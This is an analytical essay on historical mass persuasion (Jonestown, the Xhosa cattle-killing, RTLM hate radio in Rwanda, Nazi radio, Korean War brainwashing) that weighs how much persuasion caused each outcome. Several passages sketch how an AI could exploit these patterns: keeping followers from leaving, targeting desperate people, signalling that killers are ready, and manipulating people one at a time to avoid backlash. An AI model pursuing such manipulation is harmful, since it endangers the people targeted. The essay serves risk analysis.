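Many survivors remember a loyalty test in San Francisco, before the migration, when Jones gave people a drink and then told them it was poison. Moore (2013) traces open discussion of suicide in Jonestown to September 1977. Jones said that enemies were about to kill everyone and called for a vote on whether to die first. Tim Carter, a survivor, wrote in 2006 that only two people voted in favour and that three more joined them in a second vote the next day. All five were women in the leadership. Jones then told Guyana's deputy prime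 minister by radio that all but two residents had voted to die rather than return to the United States.

Residents were still arguing with Jones on 16 February 1978. Many proposed moving to Africa, and others wanted to stand and fight. Edith Roller, a committed member who kept a diary, suggested sending the young people to join a revolution in an African country. Jones said there was no alternative to suicide, and he ordered everyone to queue for what they believed was poison. Residents called such emergencies, in which they declared themselves ready to die, "White Nights". Moore estimates that there were about half a dozen. The writer Julia Scheeres says that Jones held votes on dying "night after night".

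In September 1977, Jones won over only a handful of his own leaders, if Carter remembered the votes correctly. Fourteen months later, only one person objected at length. Jones's main argument was the same both times, that enemies were coming and death was better than capture. But by the second time, people had become tired, cut off from the outside world and used to hearing about mass death. The danger was also more believable, because Jones's men had just shot a congressman. Residents who knew of the shooting had good reason to expect soldiers, even if the soldiers would not have tortured anyone.

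### Suicide or murder?

The first reports called the deaths a mass suicide. Within ten days, a *New York Times* reporter called them a "mass murder-suicide", and people still disagree about which term fits.

The children did not commit suicide, since they could not meaningfully choose to die. Moore argues that their parents killed them but did not murder them, because the parents believed they were saving the children from something worse. That belief might affect how much we blame the parents, but it does not mean that Jones persuaded the children. The real dispute is about the 600 or so adults.

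The main evidence that adults chose to die is a tape recording of the final meeting. On it, one resident, Christine Miller, proposes alternatives and speaks up for the children, and others shout her down. Nobody else on the tape clearly objects. Rhodes, who escaped while people were dying, always said that most of the adults died willingly.

Moore adds in *The Sacrament of Suicide* that members had discussed and rehearsed suicide for years. She rejects the idea that guards forced people to take the poison; the guards eventually took it too. She thinks most adults took it because they had just seen the children die. The Jonestown Institute likewise says there is no evidence that anyone was forced at gunpoint. But Moore has no doubt that some adults were murdered, including elderly people found dead in their living quarters. She originally called all the deaths suicides but later changed her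 mind.

The tape is weaker evidence of consent than it may seem. It has gaps, and we cannot know from it what people were thinking if they kept quiet after hearing the crowd turn on Miller. Moore compares the rehearsals to military training, which wears down soldiers' reluctance to kill, but survivors say they went along with the drills as an empty ritual. Rhodes testified that he realised the poison was real only when he saw a child dying, so some early participants may have thought it was another test.

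People's earlier promises to die are unreliable too. When residents had to write down what they would do on a final White Night, Thom Bogue promised to die killing an enemy. But he had tried to escape many times, and he got out with Ryan. People who asked to go home were punished, so residents had good reason to write such promises whether or not they meant them.

Several people who were there call the deaths murder. Carter and Leslie Wagner-Wilson, who escaped with her three-year-old son, reject the term "mass suicide" in comments reported by the magazine Who. Tim Reiterman, a reporter wounded at the airstrip, calls it mass murder in Time's *Q&A*, citing the children and the way Jones had isolated his people. In *Was It Murder or Suicide*, a 2006 forum in the jonestown report, Josef Dieckman argues that residents could choose only whether to die by their own hand or someone else's. The sociologist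 John R. Hall, quoted in the same forum, thinks the armed guards amounted to at least implicit coercion, but notes that Jones proposed a collective act and that nobody tried to stop it by tipping over the poison.

Only seven bodies were autopsied, and the medical evidence doesn't settle how many people died voluntarily. Leslie Mootoo, Guyana's chief pathologist, saw marks on at least 70 adults that made him question whether they had died voluntarily. He told a newspaper that no more than 200 people had. But Mohmand's *Reconstructing the Jonestown Narrative* shows that Mootoo's account changed several times, and that he didn't mention forced deaths when he testified at the official inquest. The police commissioner who investigated the scene thought that most people, apart from the children and the elderly, had killed themselves.

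The inquest found that everyone at Jonestown had been murdered except for two of Jones's close aides, but its verdict deserves little weight. The jury, which never heard the tape, first decided that Jones had killed himself. The magistrate shouted at the jurors and sent them back, and ten minutes later they blamed his death on a person or persons unknown.

Moore's sister Annie, one of the planners, wrote to Jones in an undated note, "I never thought people would line up to be killed." She thought a small group would have to kill most of the others in secret. She may have underestimated how many would comply, but the note suggests that Jones's circle did not take his ability to persuade people for granted.

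The adults probably died for a mixture of reasons. Some seem to have wanted to die for the cause, some believed a lie about what was coming, some saw no way out, and some were killed against their will. Nobody knows how many were in each group. Even those who died willingly had little chance to check what Jones told them and were not free to leave, so their deaths are poor evidence of what persuasion alone can do.

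### Who resisted

Most people who resisted Jones did so by leaving. The eight who quit in 1973 first wrote him an eleven-page letter complaining about the leadership's preoccupation with sex, the promotion of white members over Black ones and a lack of revolutionary commitment. They still believed in the Temple's ideals and judged its leaders by them. Several others left after Jones had a man beaten for sexually abusing a boy.

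Deborah Layton Blakey escaped from Jonestown in May 1978 and warned in a sworn statement that mass suicide was possible. She described a rehearsal in which even the children took part. Her account helped persuade Ryan to visit, but it did not protect the people still there. Conditions in Jonestown became much worse after her escape.

Ryan's visit gave residents outside witnesses and seats on a plane. Most of the fifteen who left with him came from two families. Others probably wanted to go too, but those leaving had to say so in front of the whole community, and families split up over it. Eleven more residents, including two family groups, had slipped away that morning. They said they were going on a picnic and then followed the railway line to another town.

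Two men escaped after the deaths had begun. Rhodes went with a nurse to fetch equipment, slipped out of a back door and hid under a building. Stanley Clayton, a cook, told the guards he was going to say goodbye to friends and then ran into the bushes. Both had got into trouble before for saying they wanted to leave. They had already made up their minds about Jonestown, and that evening they needed an excuse to walk away. Miller tried to change the minds of everyone else, but she failed and died with them.

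Another 54 members in Guyana survived because they were away from Jonestown, most in Georgetown, where the Temple's basketball team was playing. A couple of hundred members were still active in the United States. The Georgetown mother who obeyed the radio order is the clearest example of someone dying on Jones's order without his guards around her. No other adult outside Jonestown did the same, but it is unclear how many heard the order, so they can't all be counted as refusing. Moore reports that many members who were in Georgetown or San Francisco still believe they would have taken the poison if they had been in Jonestown. If they are right, they survived because they were elsewhere, though they were as loyal as many who died.

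### How many of those who joined died at Jonestown

The Temple left no complete membership records, but the Jonestown Institute has estimated how many people were involved to different degrees. The percentages below compare the number of members who died with those estimates.

| Group | Estimated size | Share who died on 18 November 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Came to the Temple at least once | 16,000 to 20,000 | About 5% |
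| Gave personal details for a membership card in California | 4,800 to 5,000 | 18% to 19% |
| Applied to move to Guyana | Over 2,000 | At most 46% |
| Were in Guyana that day | About 1,000 | About 91% |
| Began that day in Jonestown | About 940 | Over 96% |

The membership cards are probably the best measure of who had joined, and by that count a little under a fifth of members died. Hall's higher figure of 7,500 members in California in 1973 would lower the share to about 12%. All these numbers include children, and some of the dead, such as babies born in Guyana, had never joined.

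Most of the people who joined Peoples Temple had left by 1978 or were still in California, so Jones did not lead most of his followers to their deaths. At each stage he asked for more, and some people refused and dropped out. Those who doubted his prophecy stayed in Indiana, others left over the beatings, and thousands never applied to go to Guyana. The members who remained were more committed on average, and they heard less criticism because the critics had gone. The eight who wrote the letter in 1973 might have supported Miller in 1978 if they had still been there.

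Selection cannot explain everything, because many people did not go to Jonestown out of devotion to Jones. Children went because their parents took them, and some adults probably went to stay with their families. Selection also depended on people being able to leave. Members who lost faith in California could walk out, which made the remaining group more loyal, but those who lost faith in Jonestown had to stay, and many of them probably died there.

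The death rate of over 96% at Jonestown is therefore very weak evidence of how an ordinary person would respond to a persuader like Jones, because it comes from a small group that remained after years of selection and could no longer leave. An AI acting as a charismatic leader might have a much larger audience, so it could lose an even greater share of it than Jones did and still gather a far larger number of devoted followers. But to repeat what happened at Jonestown, it would also need some way to stop them from leaving when they changed their minds.

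## The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57

The people who died at Jonestown were those who had stayed in a much larger church while others left over the years. The Xhosa, a farming people in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, had not been selected in this way. Between April 1856 and May 1857, most of them killed their cattle and stopped planting because a girl of about fifteen called Nongqawuse had said that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Tens of thousands starved. Those who took part expected plenty to eat and a return to youth, so they only had to accept a false prediction, which is a much smaller step than accepting death.

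*The Dead Will Arise* (1989), by J. B. Peires, is the best-known modern account. It examines the roles of Nongqawuse, her uncle Mhlakaza and the British governor, Sir George Grey, and historians still argue about all three.

### How the prophecy spread

William Gqoba, a Xhosa newspaper editor who had lived through the events, published an account of the first vision in 1888. Bradford and Qotole's *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse’s Era)* reprints it. In Gqoba's account, Nongqawuse and a younger girl were keeping birds off the crops when two strangers appeared and gave the names of men who had died long before. They said that the whole nation would rise from the dead. First the people had to kill all their cattle, because people whose hands were defiled by witchcraft had reared them. They also had to give up witchcraft, stop cultivating, and build new houses, grain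 pits and cattle-folds.

People at home laughed at the girls. Mhlakaza later went to the river with some other men, but the strangers would not show themselves and the girls had to relay what they said. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, sent a minor chief to investigate, but the chief did not see them either. Gqoba wrote three decades later, and documents from 1856 do not support his story of a great early meeting of chiefs at Mhlakaza's home.

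Mhlakaza became the prophecy's spokesman, and he and his niece received visitors at the Gxarha river. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) reports that the niece pointed out black shapes in the water and said they were the "new people", waiting for the last cow to die. Some visitors who came ready to believe went home as firm unbelievers. One was Mjuza, the son of a famous prophet, who had hoped his father would return from the dead.

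Sarhili was convinced, and his support mattered most. He had little power to command the other chiefs, who ruled their own districts, but he had great moral authority. At first, according to an early report, he killed cattle only in herds that were already diseased, and he kept his grain. Later he fully supported the orders to slaughter cattle, destroy grain and leave the fields unsown.

People did not simply obey their rulers, though. A missionary reported that when he reminded people that their chiefs disapproved, they answered that they didn't care for their chiefs. Two chiefs who opposed the killing, Kama and Siwani, lost most of their followers to nephews who supported it. Most Xhosa never met Nongqawuse but heard rumours, some about miracles and some about fraud, and each head of a homestead had to decide which to believe.

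### Why people believed it

A cattle disease had made killing cattle look sensible before Nongqawuse's prophecy. Lungsickness, a form of pneumonia, arrived in 1853 with a shipload of Dutch bulls and killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. The disease had no cure, and an animal could carry it unnoticed for many months. People could not eat the meat of a sick animal or legally sell its hide. A farmer who expected to lose his herd anyway therefore did better to slaughter early, and some were already doing so in 1855. These farmers had little to lose by following the prophecy's first instruction, which was to kill their cattle.

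The disease also came soon after the Xhosa lost the war of 1850–53 against the British, whose troops burned their crops and seized their cattle. Many had lost land, and some had to work on settlers' farms. Grey, who arrived in late 1854, was placing British magistrates over the chiefs. News of British defeats in the Crimean War then raised hopes of rescue. In 1855 at least five prophets were announcing that the Russians were black, that they were dead Xhosa warriors come back to life, and that they were on their way.

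The Xhosa already had reasons to believe that killing their cattle might help. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) shows that they blamed major disasters on witchcraft or on people's own wrongdoing. "Witchcraft" included sexual misconduct and other moral failings as well as sorcery, so hardly anyone could deny that it was present. On this view, the surviving cattle were tainted and would contaminate the pure herds that were coming. People usually made peace with the spirits through sacrifice. Two earlier prophets had already told people to kill cattle of certain colours, and one of them had also told people to destroy their grain.

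Nongqawuse's claims about the resurrection fitted what many Xhosa already believed, so epistemic vigilance gave them little protection. The Xhosa thought that dead relatives stayed close by and affected daily life, and missionaries had been teaching for forty years that the dead would rise. Mhala, a chief who believed Nongqawuse, asked why cattle should not rise as well as people.

Peires calls lungsickness a necessary cause of the movement. Chief Anta's cattle never caught it, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. Chief Feni held out until the disease reached his herd in April 1857. He then began killing his cattle, although the prophecy had already failed several times. But Peires has no evidence of when lungsickness became common in some of the districts that joined late, so his argument is weaker there.

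The disease alone was not enough to make people obey the prophecy. The Mfengu, African allies of the British who lived alongside the Xhosa, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle in places, yet almost none of them obeyed. They had gained land from the wars in which the Xhosa lost it, so they had much less reason to want the world remade.

### Believers and unbelievers

The Xhosa called believers *amathamba*, "soft ones", and unbelievers *amagogotya*, "hard ones". "Soft" was a compliment for people who put the community before themselves, while "hard" suggested stinginess. Bradford and Qotole offer another explanation of *amagogotya*. An *igogo* was a kind of seer, and *amagogotya* were people who refused to believe one, in some cases because they had learned to distrust all seers.

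Peires looked for what divided believers from unbelievers and found exceptions to almost every rule. Some men who had fought the British hardest rejected the prophecy, while Phatho, who had helped the British, believed it. Unbelievers were not mostly Christians, and many believed firmly in witchcraft. Both sides included old and young people. Women mostly supported the movement, which promised an end to hard labour and, for widows, the return of their husbands. But when one young woman's father told her to look at the new people on a hillside, she laughed and said she could see only thorn bushes. He threatened to kill her if she said so again.

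Wealth and independence were a better guide to who would disbelieve the prophecy. Unbelievers included many rich councillors who had begun to sell grain and meat instead of sharing them. Soga, a leading unbeliever, had eight wives and charged his neighbours for food. Such men had more to lose and relied less on other people's goodwill. Officials seldom recorded why poor families kept their cattle, so the evidence comes mostly from prominent men.

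Some of these resisters checked the evidence and found it unconvincing, but others may have reached the right answer mainly because they could not bear to part with their property. When Smith, Mhala's unbelieving son, heard that his refusal was killing his father, he replied, "I would kill him before I would kill my cattle."

### How each failure increased the pressure

Nongqawuse first predicted the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When nothing happened, Sarhili said that people had sold some of their cattle instead of sacrificing them, so believers stopped selling and began to sacrifice. Further dates passed in November, January and February, and the movement ended only after another disappointment in May 1857.

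The prophecy could survive these failures because its main condition was that *all* the cattle had to die. As long as one man kept a cow, believers could blame him for the delay. Neither side could prove the other wrong unless the unbelievers killed their own herds and waited. Peires notes that the resisters therefore delayed the discovery that the prophecies were false.

After every failure, believers were also hungrier and had more reason to be angry with neighbours who still had milk and grain. Believers tried to kill unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, until the country was close to civil war. Soga's younger brother died defending the family's herd. Gqoba wrote that many people killed their cattle unwillingly because relatives threatened them with spears. Wives left husbands who kept planting, and some heads of homesteads made poorer dependants kill their few animals or leave.

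Many unbelievers gave in and killed their cattle. In Mhala's chiefdom, the senior councillors at first opposed the order, but seven of the ten great councillors eventually slaughtered their cattle. One of Sarhili's councillors, Gxabagxaba, said he was killing his herd to obey his king, not because he believed the prophets. He went mad and died soon afterwards. More people therefore took part than the prophecy persuaded, because the rest acted out of loyalty or under coercion.

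By February the spring sowing season had passed. Someone who stopped believing then could not get his cattle back or harvest a crop he had never planted. Believing in one more date may have been easier than admitting that his family would starve for nothing.

### How many cattle and people died

The usual figures come from Peires, who took most of them from people living at the time.

| | Estimate | Basis |
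|---|---|---|
| Cattle killed | 400,000 | A letter from a colonial official, Charles Brownlee, in January 1857 |
| People who starved | 40,000 | A Cape newspaper in March 1858 and an Anglican bishop |
| People who left home to find food | At least 40,000 | 29,142 Xhosa who registered for work in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857, plus an allowance for others |
| Men who took part | About 85% | The fall in the male population of seven chiefdoms during 1857 |

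Brownlee wrote four months before the movement ended, and nobody had counted the herds. Peires says the figure for deaths agrees with his own estimate. Historians who disagree with him about other things, including Bradford and Qotole, also write of tens of thousands dead. The number who left is slightly more reliable because officials kept a register, but it missed people who crossed the border illegally or fled to other African peoples.

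The 85% figure needs the most care. Peires compared the number of men in seven chiefdoms in January 1857 with the number in December. Only 16.6% remained, and he took this as a rough guide to how many had refused. But the number who stayed can differ from the number who refused. In one of the seven chiefdoms, under Chief Sandile, about 800 of some 6,700 men remained, while Brownlee put the number of unbelievers at 250. Elsewhere, some unbelievers may have left because they were hungry or afraid. The seven chiefdoms were also the worst affected ones in British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa country that Britain had annexed. Peires's 1987 article applies the figure to all Xhosa men, which probably overstates the share who believed, though it was very likely still a large majority.

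### Was it a plot?

Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had organised the killing in order to start a war. Peires rejected this in *The Late Great Plot* (1985), though he acknowledged that a mass of documents seemed to support it. According to Bradford and Qotole, Grey and his officials relied on the claim when they took most of the Xhosa's land. Gqoba attacked the theory in 1888, and Brownlee, by then retired, defended it under false names.

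Many Xhosa have believed the opposite, that Grey tricked their ancestors into ruin. Peires dismissed both theories as fantastic. Grey certainly exploited the disaster, but that is not evidence he caused it. Bradford and Qotole trace the wider religious movement back to 1850, four years before he arrived.

Klaas (2025) argues in *Rectifying the ‘false’ colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling* that the British used lungsickness as a biological weapon, that the Xhosa killed cattle only to stop it spreading, and that the story of the prophecy was a cover-up. If he were right, the cattle-killing would not be a case of persuasion. But the disease was already spreading through the Cape in early 1854, before Grey arrived, and it devastated Britain's Mfengu allies. Disease control would not explain why people stopped planting, and Gqoba described the prophecy even though he attacked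 the colonial version.

Historians also disagree about who the persuader was. Peires identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would help explain the Christian ideas in the prophecy. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, says the evidence disproves this identification. Bradford and Qotole object that historians have spent decades on Mhlakaza, although Gqoba and his critics concentrated on Nongqawuse. They also point out that the debaters of 1888 hardly mentioned lungsickness. Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse’s Prophecies Revisited*, similarly argues that historians have given too little weight to her influence and to Xhosa religion. The disease and the religion are compatible explanations, because dying cattle gave people a reason to look for a remedy and their religion made this remedy seem right.

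### A rumour in a time of crisis

The cattle-killing shows that a ruinous belief can win over most of a society without mass media. Messengers, visitors and gossip carried it across many separate chiefdoms within months. Faster communication might have helped the belief spread, but it might also have brought quicker news of each failed prophecy. That news alone would not have stopped the belief, since everyone could see that the dead had not risen and believers had an explanation ready.

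The movement also didn't need an exceptional persuader. Nongqawuse was a girl whose own household laughed at her, and other prophets had been saying much the same for a year. Her success probably owed less to her eloquence than to the dying cattle, the lost war and the king's support. Lungsickness later spread across Africa, and Peires knows of nowhere else where it led to a movement like this.

This makes the case weak evidence that a clever speaker could persuade a comfortable population to destroy its food, but stronger evidence that desperate people may do so if they believe it will end their hardship. An AI trying to cause such a disaster could look for people who were already losing their livelihood and support whichever of their prophets they had begun to believe, without having to invent a new belief.

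## Hate radio and the Rwandan genocide, 1994

Between April and July 1994, members of Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, a minority of about 10%, along with many Hutu who opposed the killing. The radio station RTLM, often called the "radio machete", urged people to kill. Hills kept some villages from receiving it, so researchers can compare villages with and without reception. This is closer to an experiment than the Xhosa case, where nobody can now compare people who heard Nongqawuse's prophecy with people who did not. Researchers disagree about how much of the violence RTLM caused, and it is even less clear how much of its influence was persuasion.

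### What RTLM broadcast

In 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees invaded Rwanda from Uganda. Hutu hardliners with close ties to the government launched RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines) in July 1993, a month before the president signed a peace agreement with the rebels. Justice Initiative's *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* names Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza as the station's founders. Nahimana had run the agency that regulated the media, and he gave RTLM's journalists scripts to read.

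RTLM attracted listeners with pop music, phone-ins and gossip. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and many distrusted the state station, Radio Rwanda. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down President Habyarimana's plane. The next morning Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported the news.

Before the president's death, RTLM told listeners that Tutsi had oppressed Hutu throughout history and were about to do so again. Presenters called the rebels *inyenzi*, "cockroaches", and often used the word for Tutsi in general. They also accused particular civilians of helping the rebels. After his death, they called openly for extermination. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) describes broadcasts that named people as enemies, explained where to find them and read out the number plates of the cars they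 were fleeing in. Many of the people named were later murdered.

RTLM was only one of the pressures on its listeners. A witness told the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a United Nations court, about a roadblock where about fifteen militiamen had machetes, grenades, guns and a radio tuned to RTLM. According to the tribunal's 2003 judgment, the witness heard Barayagwiza tell the men to kill Tutsi who could not show the right party card. The court convicted both founders of inciting genocide, and in 2007 its appeals chamber clarified the distinction between hate speech and incitement.

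### Comparing villages behind different hills

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the effect of RTLM's broadcasts by comparing villages within the same commune, a small administrative district. Comparing villages across the whole country would be misleading because the main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west, where the hardliners had their political base, so villages near it differed from others in many ways besides reception. The study also adjusts for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how hilly it was. A ridge might block the signal to only one of two villages in a commune that are equally high and equally far from the transmitter. The ridge's position is close to chance, so if the village with reception had more killers, the broadcasts are a likely reason.

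He used engineers' software to predict the signal in squares 90 metres wide, then calculated the share of each village that RTLM reached. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, there were about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 cases of violence by individuals. His sample covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

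A village with full RTLM coverage had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. But few villages had nearly full coverage, and in half of all villages the signal reached a tenth of the area or less, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM caused about 10% of all participation in the genocide, or 51,000 participants. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence. If deaths rose in proportion to participation, the broadcasts caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls that assumption speculative.

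Two checks support the result. Radio Rwanda was much less extreme than RTLM, and its reception had no detectable effect, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than radio itself. Because the court records might be unreliable, he also checked a household survey from 1999–2000. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, but only if they had lived there during the genocide.

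Much of the effect reached people who could not receive the station. Militia violence rose in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had reception, and this spillover accounted for 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members he attributed to RTLM. That number is very uncertain, since the data are also compatible with a spillover a quarter as strong. But a spillover fits what killers told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld about militiamen who drove in from nearby areas to lead the larger attacks and pushed the locals hard. Individual violence did not spread this way.

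### What the killers said

In 2002, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 prisoners, chosen at random in 15 prisons, who had confessed to taking part in the genocide and been sentenced. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) presents the results. According to a shorter version of the article, Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, about 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most joined after someone approached them in person, usually a local official or a group of violent men going from house to house. They said they had acted out of obedience, fear of other Hutu, fear of the rebels, anger or a wish to loot.

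Convicted killers may lie, and people often don't know what influenced them. But blaming the radio would have made these men look less guilty, so it is striking that so few did.

Straus also points out that most of the killing took place in April, whereas the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. The killing began at once in some regions and took two weeks or more to start in others, and these differences did not match any of four guesses about where RTLM could be heard. The tribunal's judgment lists only about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming a person or place, mostly around the capital, Kigali. Even if there were twenty times as many such cases, they would make up a tiny fraction of the attacks.

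This timing evidence is weaker than the interviews. Only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed definitely come from the first month, so worse broadcasts may have gone unrecorded. Straus also guessed that mountainous areas had poor reception, and he counted early killing there as evidence against the radio theory. But in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, the stronger transmitter was in the mountains of the north-west.

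The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Straus was arguing against the view that radio had driven the whole genocide, a far larger effect than research on election campaigns suggests is likely. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, most of it had other causes. Straus also found that the minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more often leaders. They may have been the most willing from the start, but a few such men in each area could have recruited others in person, which would explain why militia violence spread to villages without reception. A 2019 version of *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, published after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, still concludes that radio's effects were "conditional and marginal".

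### Did reception mean listening?

Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, doubts the 10% figure because Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could hear RTLM rather than who listened. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields. Rwandans listened in bars, in taxis and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

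That makes the figure less certain, but it would usually make RTLM's effect look too small. If people in villages without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, those villages would differ less from villages with reception than if they had heard nothing. The errors could create a false effect only if they were linked to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that terrain may have influenced whether families settled on hillsides or in valleys, where reception is worse. This is possible, but he does not show that it made villages with good reception look more violent.

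He also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the reception data. This is good evidence that reception was not a major reason why some villages were more violent than others, but weaker evidence that radio had no effect, because a cause that adds about a tenth to participation can easily go undetected among larger ones.

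Danning also cites a 2017 study by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing. But communes differ from each other in many more ways than neighbouring villages do, which is why Yanagizawa-Drott avoided comparing them. Danning accepts that RTLM helped coordinate some of the killers, and that propaganda may have made other people less likely to resist.

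The 10% figure is therefore plausible but fragile. RTLM probably caused some of the violence, and very probably not most of it.

### Persuading people, or coordinating them

A broadcast can lead people to kill without changing what they think of the victims. Suppose a hundred men in a village hate their neighbours, but each would attack only if thirty others joined him and the police stayed away. If a broadcast announces that the attack has begun and that nobody will be punished, they may all act at once. The broadcast coordinates men who were already willing, by changing only what they expect other people to do. It might also coerce a man who hates nobody into joining, if it tells him that militias will treat anyone who stays at home as a traitor.

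RTLM did all of these things. It tried to make people hate and fear Tutsi, and it made clear that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish looters. It also spread the message "kill or be killed", and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% covers the combined effect of all this. His method cannot separate the parts, but some of the evidence favours one over another:

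- **Coordination.** Militia violence barely rose with coverage at low levels but rose sharply once the signal reached most of a village. One would expect this if people acted because they knew that many others had heard the same thing, though the estimates are imprecise.
- **Orders and fear.** Many of the prisoners Straus surveyed said that the authorities had told them to take part. In the commune of Maraba, killing began almost two weeks after the president's death but only a day after his successor visited. Within four days the killers had murdered most of the local Tutsi. Maraba had poor reception, so this does not show that radio was ineffective elsewhere.
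- **Persuasion.** The broadcasts had about half as much effect on total violence where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Perhaps schooling made people more critical, or perhaps they could read one of the country's thirty or more independent newspapers. But an educated listener might also have been better placed to refuse an order.

Persuasion by RTLM during the genocide therefore probably accounts for less than the 10%. However, if a year of broadcasts had made the whole country more hostile to Tutsi, partly through rumour, comparing villages with and without reception wouldn't show it, because both would have changed.

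An AI could likewise try to start a massacre by convincing people who were already willing to kill that others were ready too. Convincing them that they would go unpunished would be harder. RTLM had the backing of a government and an army, and its listeners could see that nobody stopped the killers. An AI without such backing would have to pretend to have it, and people would see that it didn't when the first killers were arrested.

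People who tried to prevent the killing had little success once armed men opposed them. Moderate Hutu delayed it in some areas, but hardliners prevailed in nearly all the territory still under government control. No genocide took place in one commune, Giti. The commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it after objections that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. If the 10% estimate is right, jamming could have saved many lives, but only if it had begun almost immediately, because most of the victims died in the first month.

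### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

Control of German radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis, so researchers can compare its effects under each. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse reception. It also uses local radio subscriptions to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners, which Yanagizawa-Drott could not do for Rwanda.

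While the democratic Weimar government controlled political news, the Nazis gained support more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the broadcasts. In an earlier draft of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that one month of Nazi radio erased the disadvantage that radio had caused the party since 1930. Radio later helped the Nazis recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

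The effect of radio therefore depended on who controlled it, and radio did not favour extremists as such. The speed of the change also suggests that years of news hostile to the Nazis had not made listeners immune to Nazi propaganda. The votes of March 1933 are better evidence of persuasion than the later denunciations, because someone who denounces a neighbour expects the police to act on it, and listeners learned from Nazi radio what the new government wanted as well as whom to hate.

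Anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had long been common. Where it had historically been rare, the propaganda backfired, and people with radio behaved less anti-Semitically than similar people without it. This is what epistemic vigilance would predict, and it suggests that the propaganda mostly strengthened existing hatred.

Backfiring is a serious problem for a broadcaster, because everyone in range hears the same programme. An AI that talks to people one at a time could encourage only those who already resent a minority, and it would avoid most of the backlash as long as people didn't tell each other what it had said.

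## Prisoners of war, religious recruits and Milgram's volunteers

Researchers can only estimate how many people a district-wide radio broadcast influences, but they could count more directly in three cases where people were pressured at close quarters. Chinese captors tried to convert prisoners during the Korean War of 1950–53, the Unification Church tried to recruit guests at its weekend workshops, and the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. Hardly any of the prisoners adopted their captors' beliefs, even though they were often hungry. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, about two thirds of the volunteers did everything he asked, although they could have walked out at any moment.

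### Where the idea of brainwashing came from

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in 1950 as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, after interviewing Chinese refugees. Wolff and Hinkle note in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* that the word became popular with the public. The Chinese Communists called their programme "thought reform". They believed that anyone who had grown up outside a Communist society had absorbed wrong beliefs, so they ran study and confession groups in schools, villages, offices and prisons.

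Americans became alarmed when airmen captured in Korea confessed to germ warfare and other prisoners signed peace petitions or praised China on the radio. In 1957 an Air Force surgeon told a civic club that about 70% of the American soldiers captured there had become traitors, according to the newspaper report *Brainwashing in Korea*. Many people thought the captors had turned Ivan Pavlov's research on conditioned reflexes into a weapon.

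Researchers who studied the returning prisoners found no such weapon. In *Brainwashing* (c. 1960), the psychologist Edgar Schein called the link to Pavlov very doubtful and concluded that the methods were neither new nor irresistible. The CIA's 1956 study *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* traced the methods to police forces that had worked by trial and error. The CIA looked for its own technique in the MKUltra programme, which began in 1953. Its researchers tried drugs such as LSD, sometimes on people who had not consented, but never found a reliable way to control anyone.

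### What the captors did

The Chinese often greeted captured soldiers with a handshake and congratulated them on their liberation. They told the men that capitalists had tricked them into fighting, and that anyone willing to learn the truth would be treated leniently. But conditions were terrible at first, and those who survived them knew that their captors could let them die. Schein reports that more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months of capture, from hunger, cold, illness and untreated wounds.

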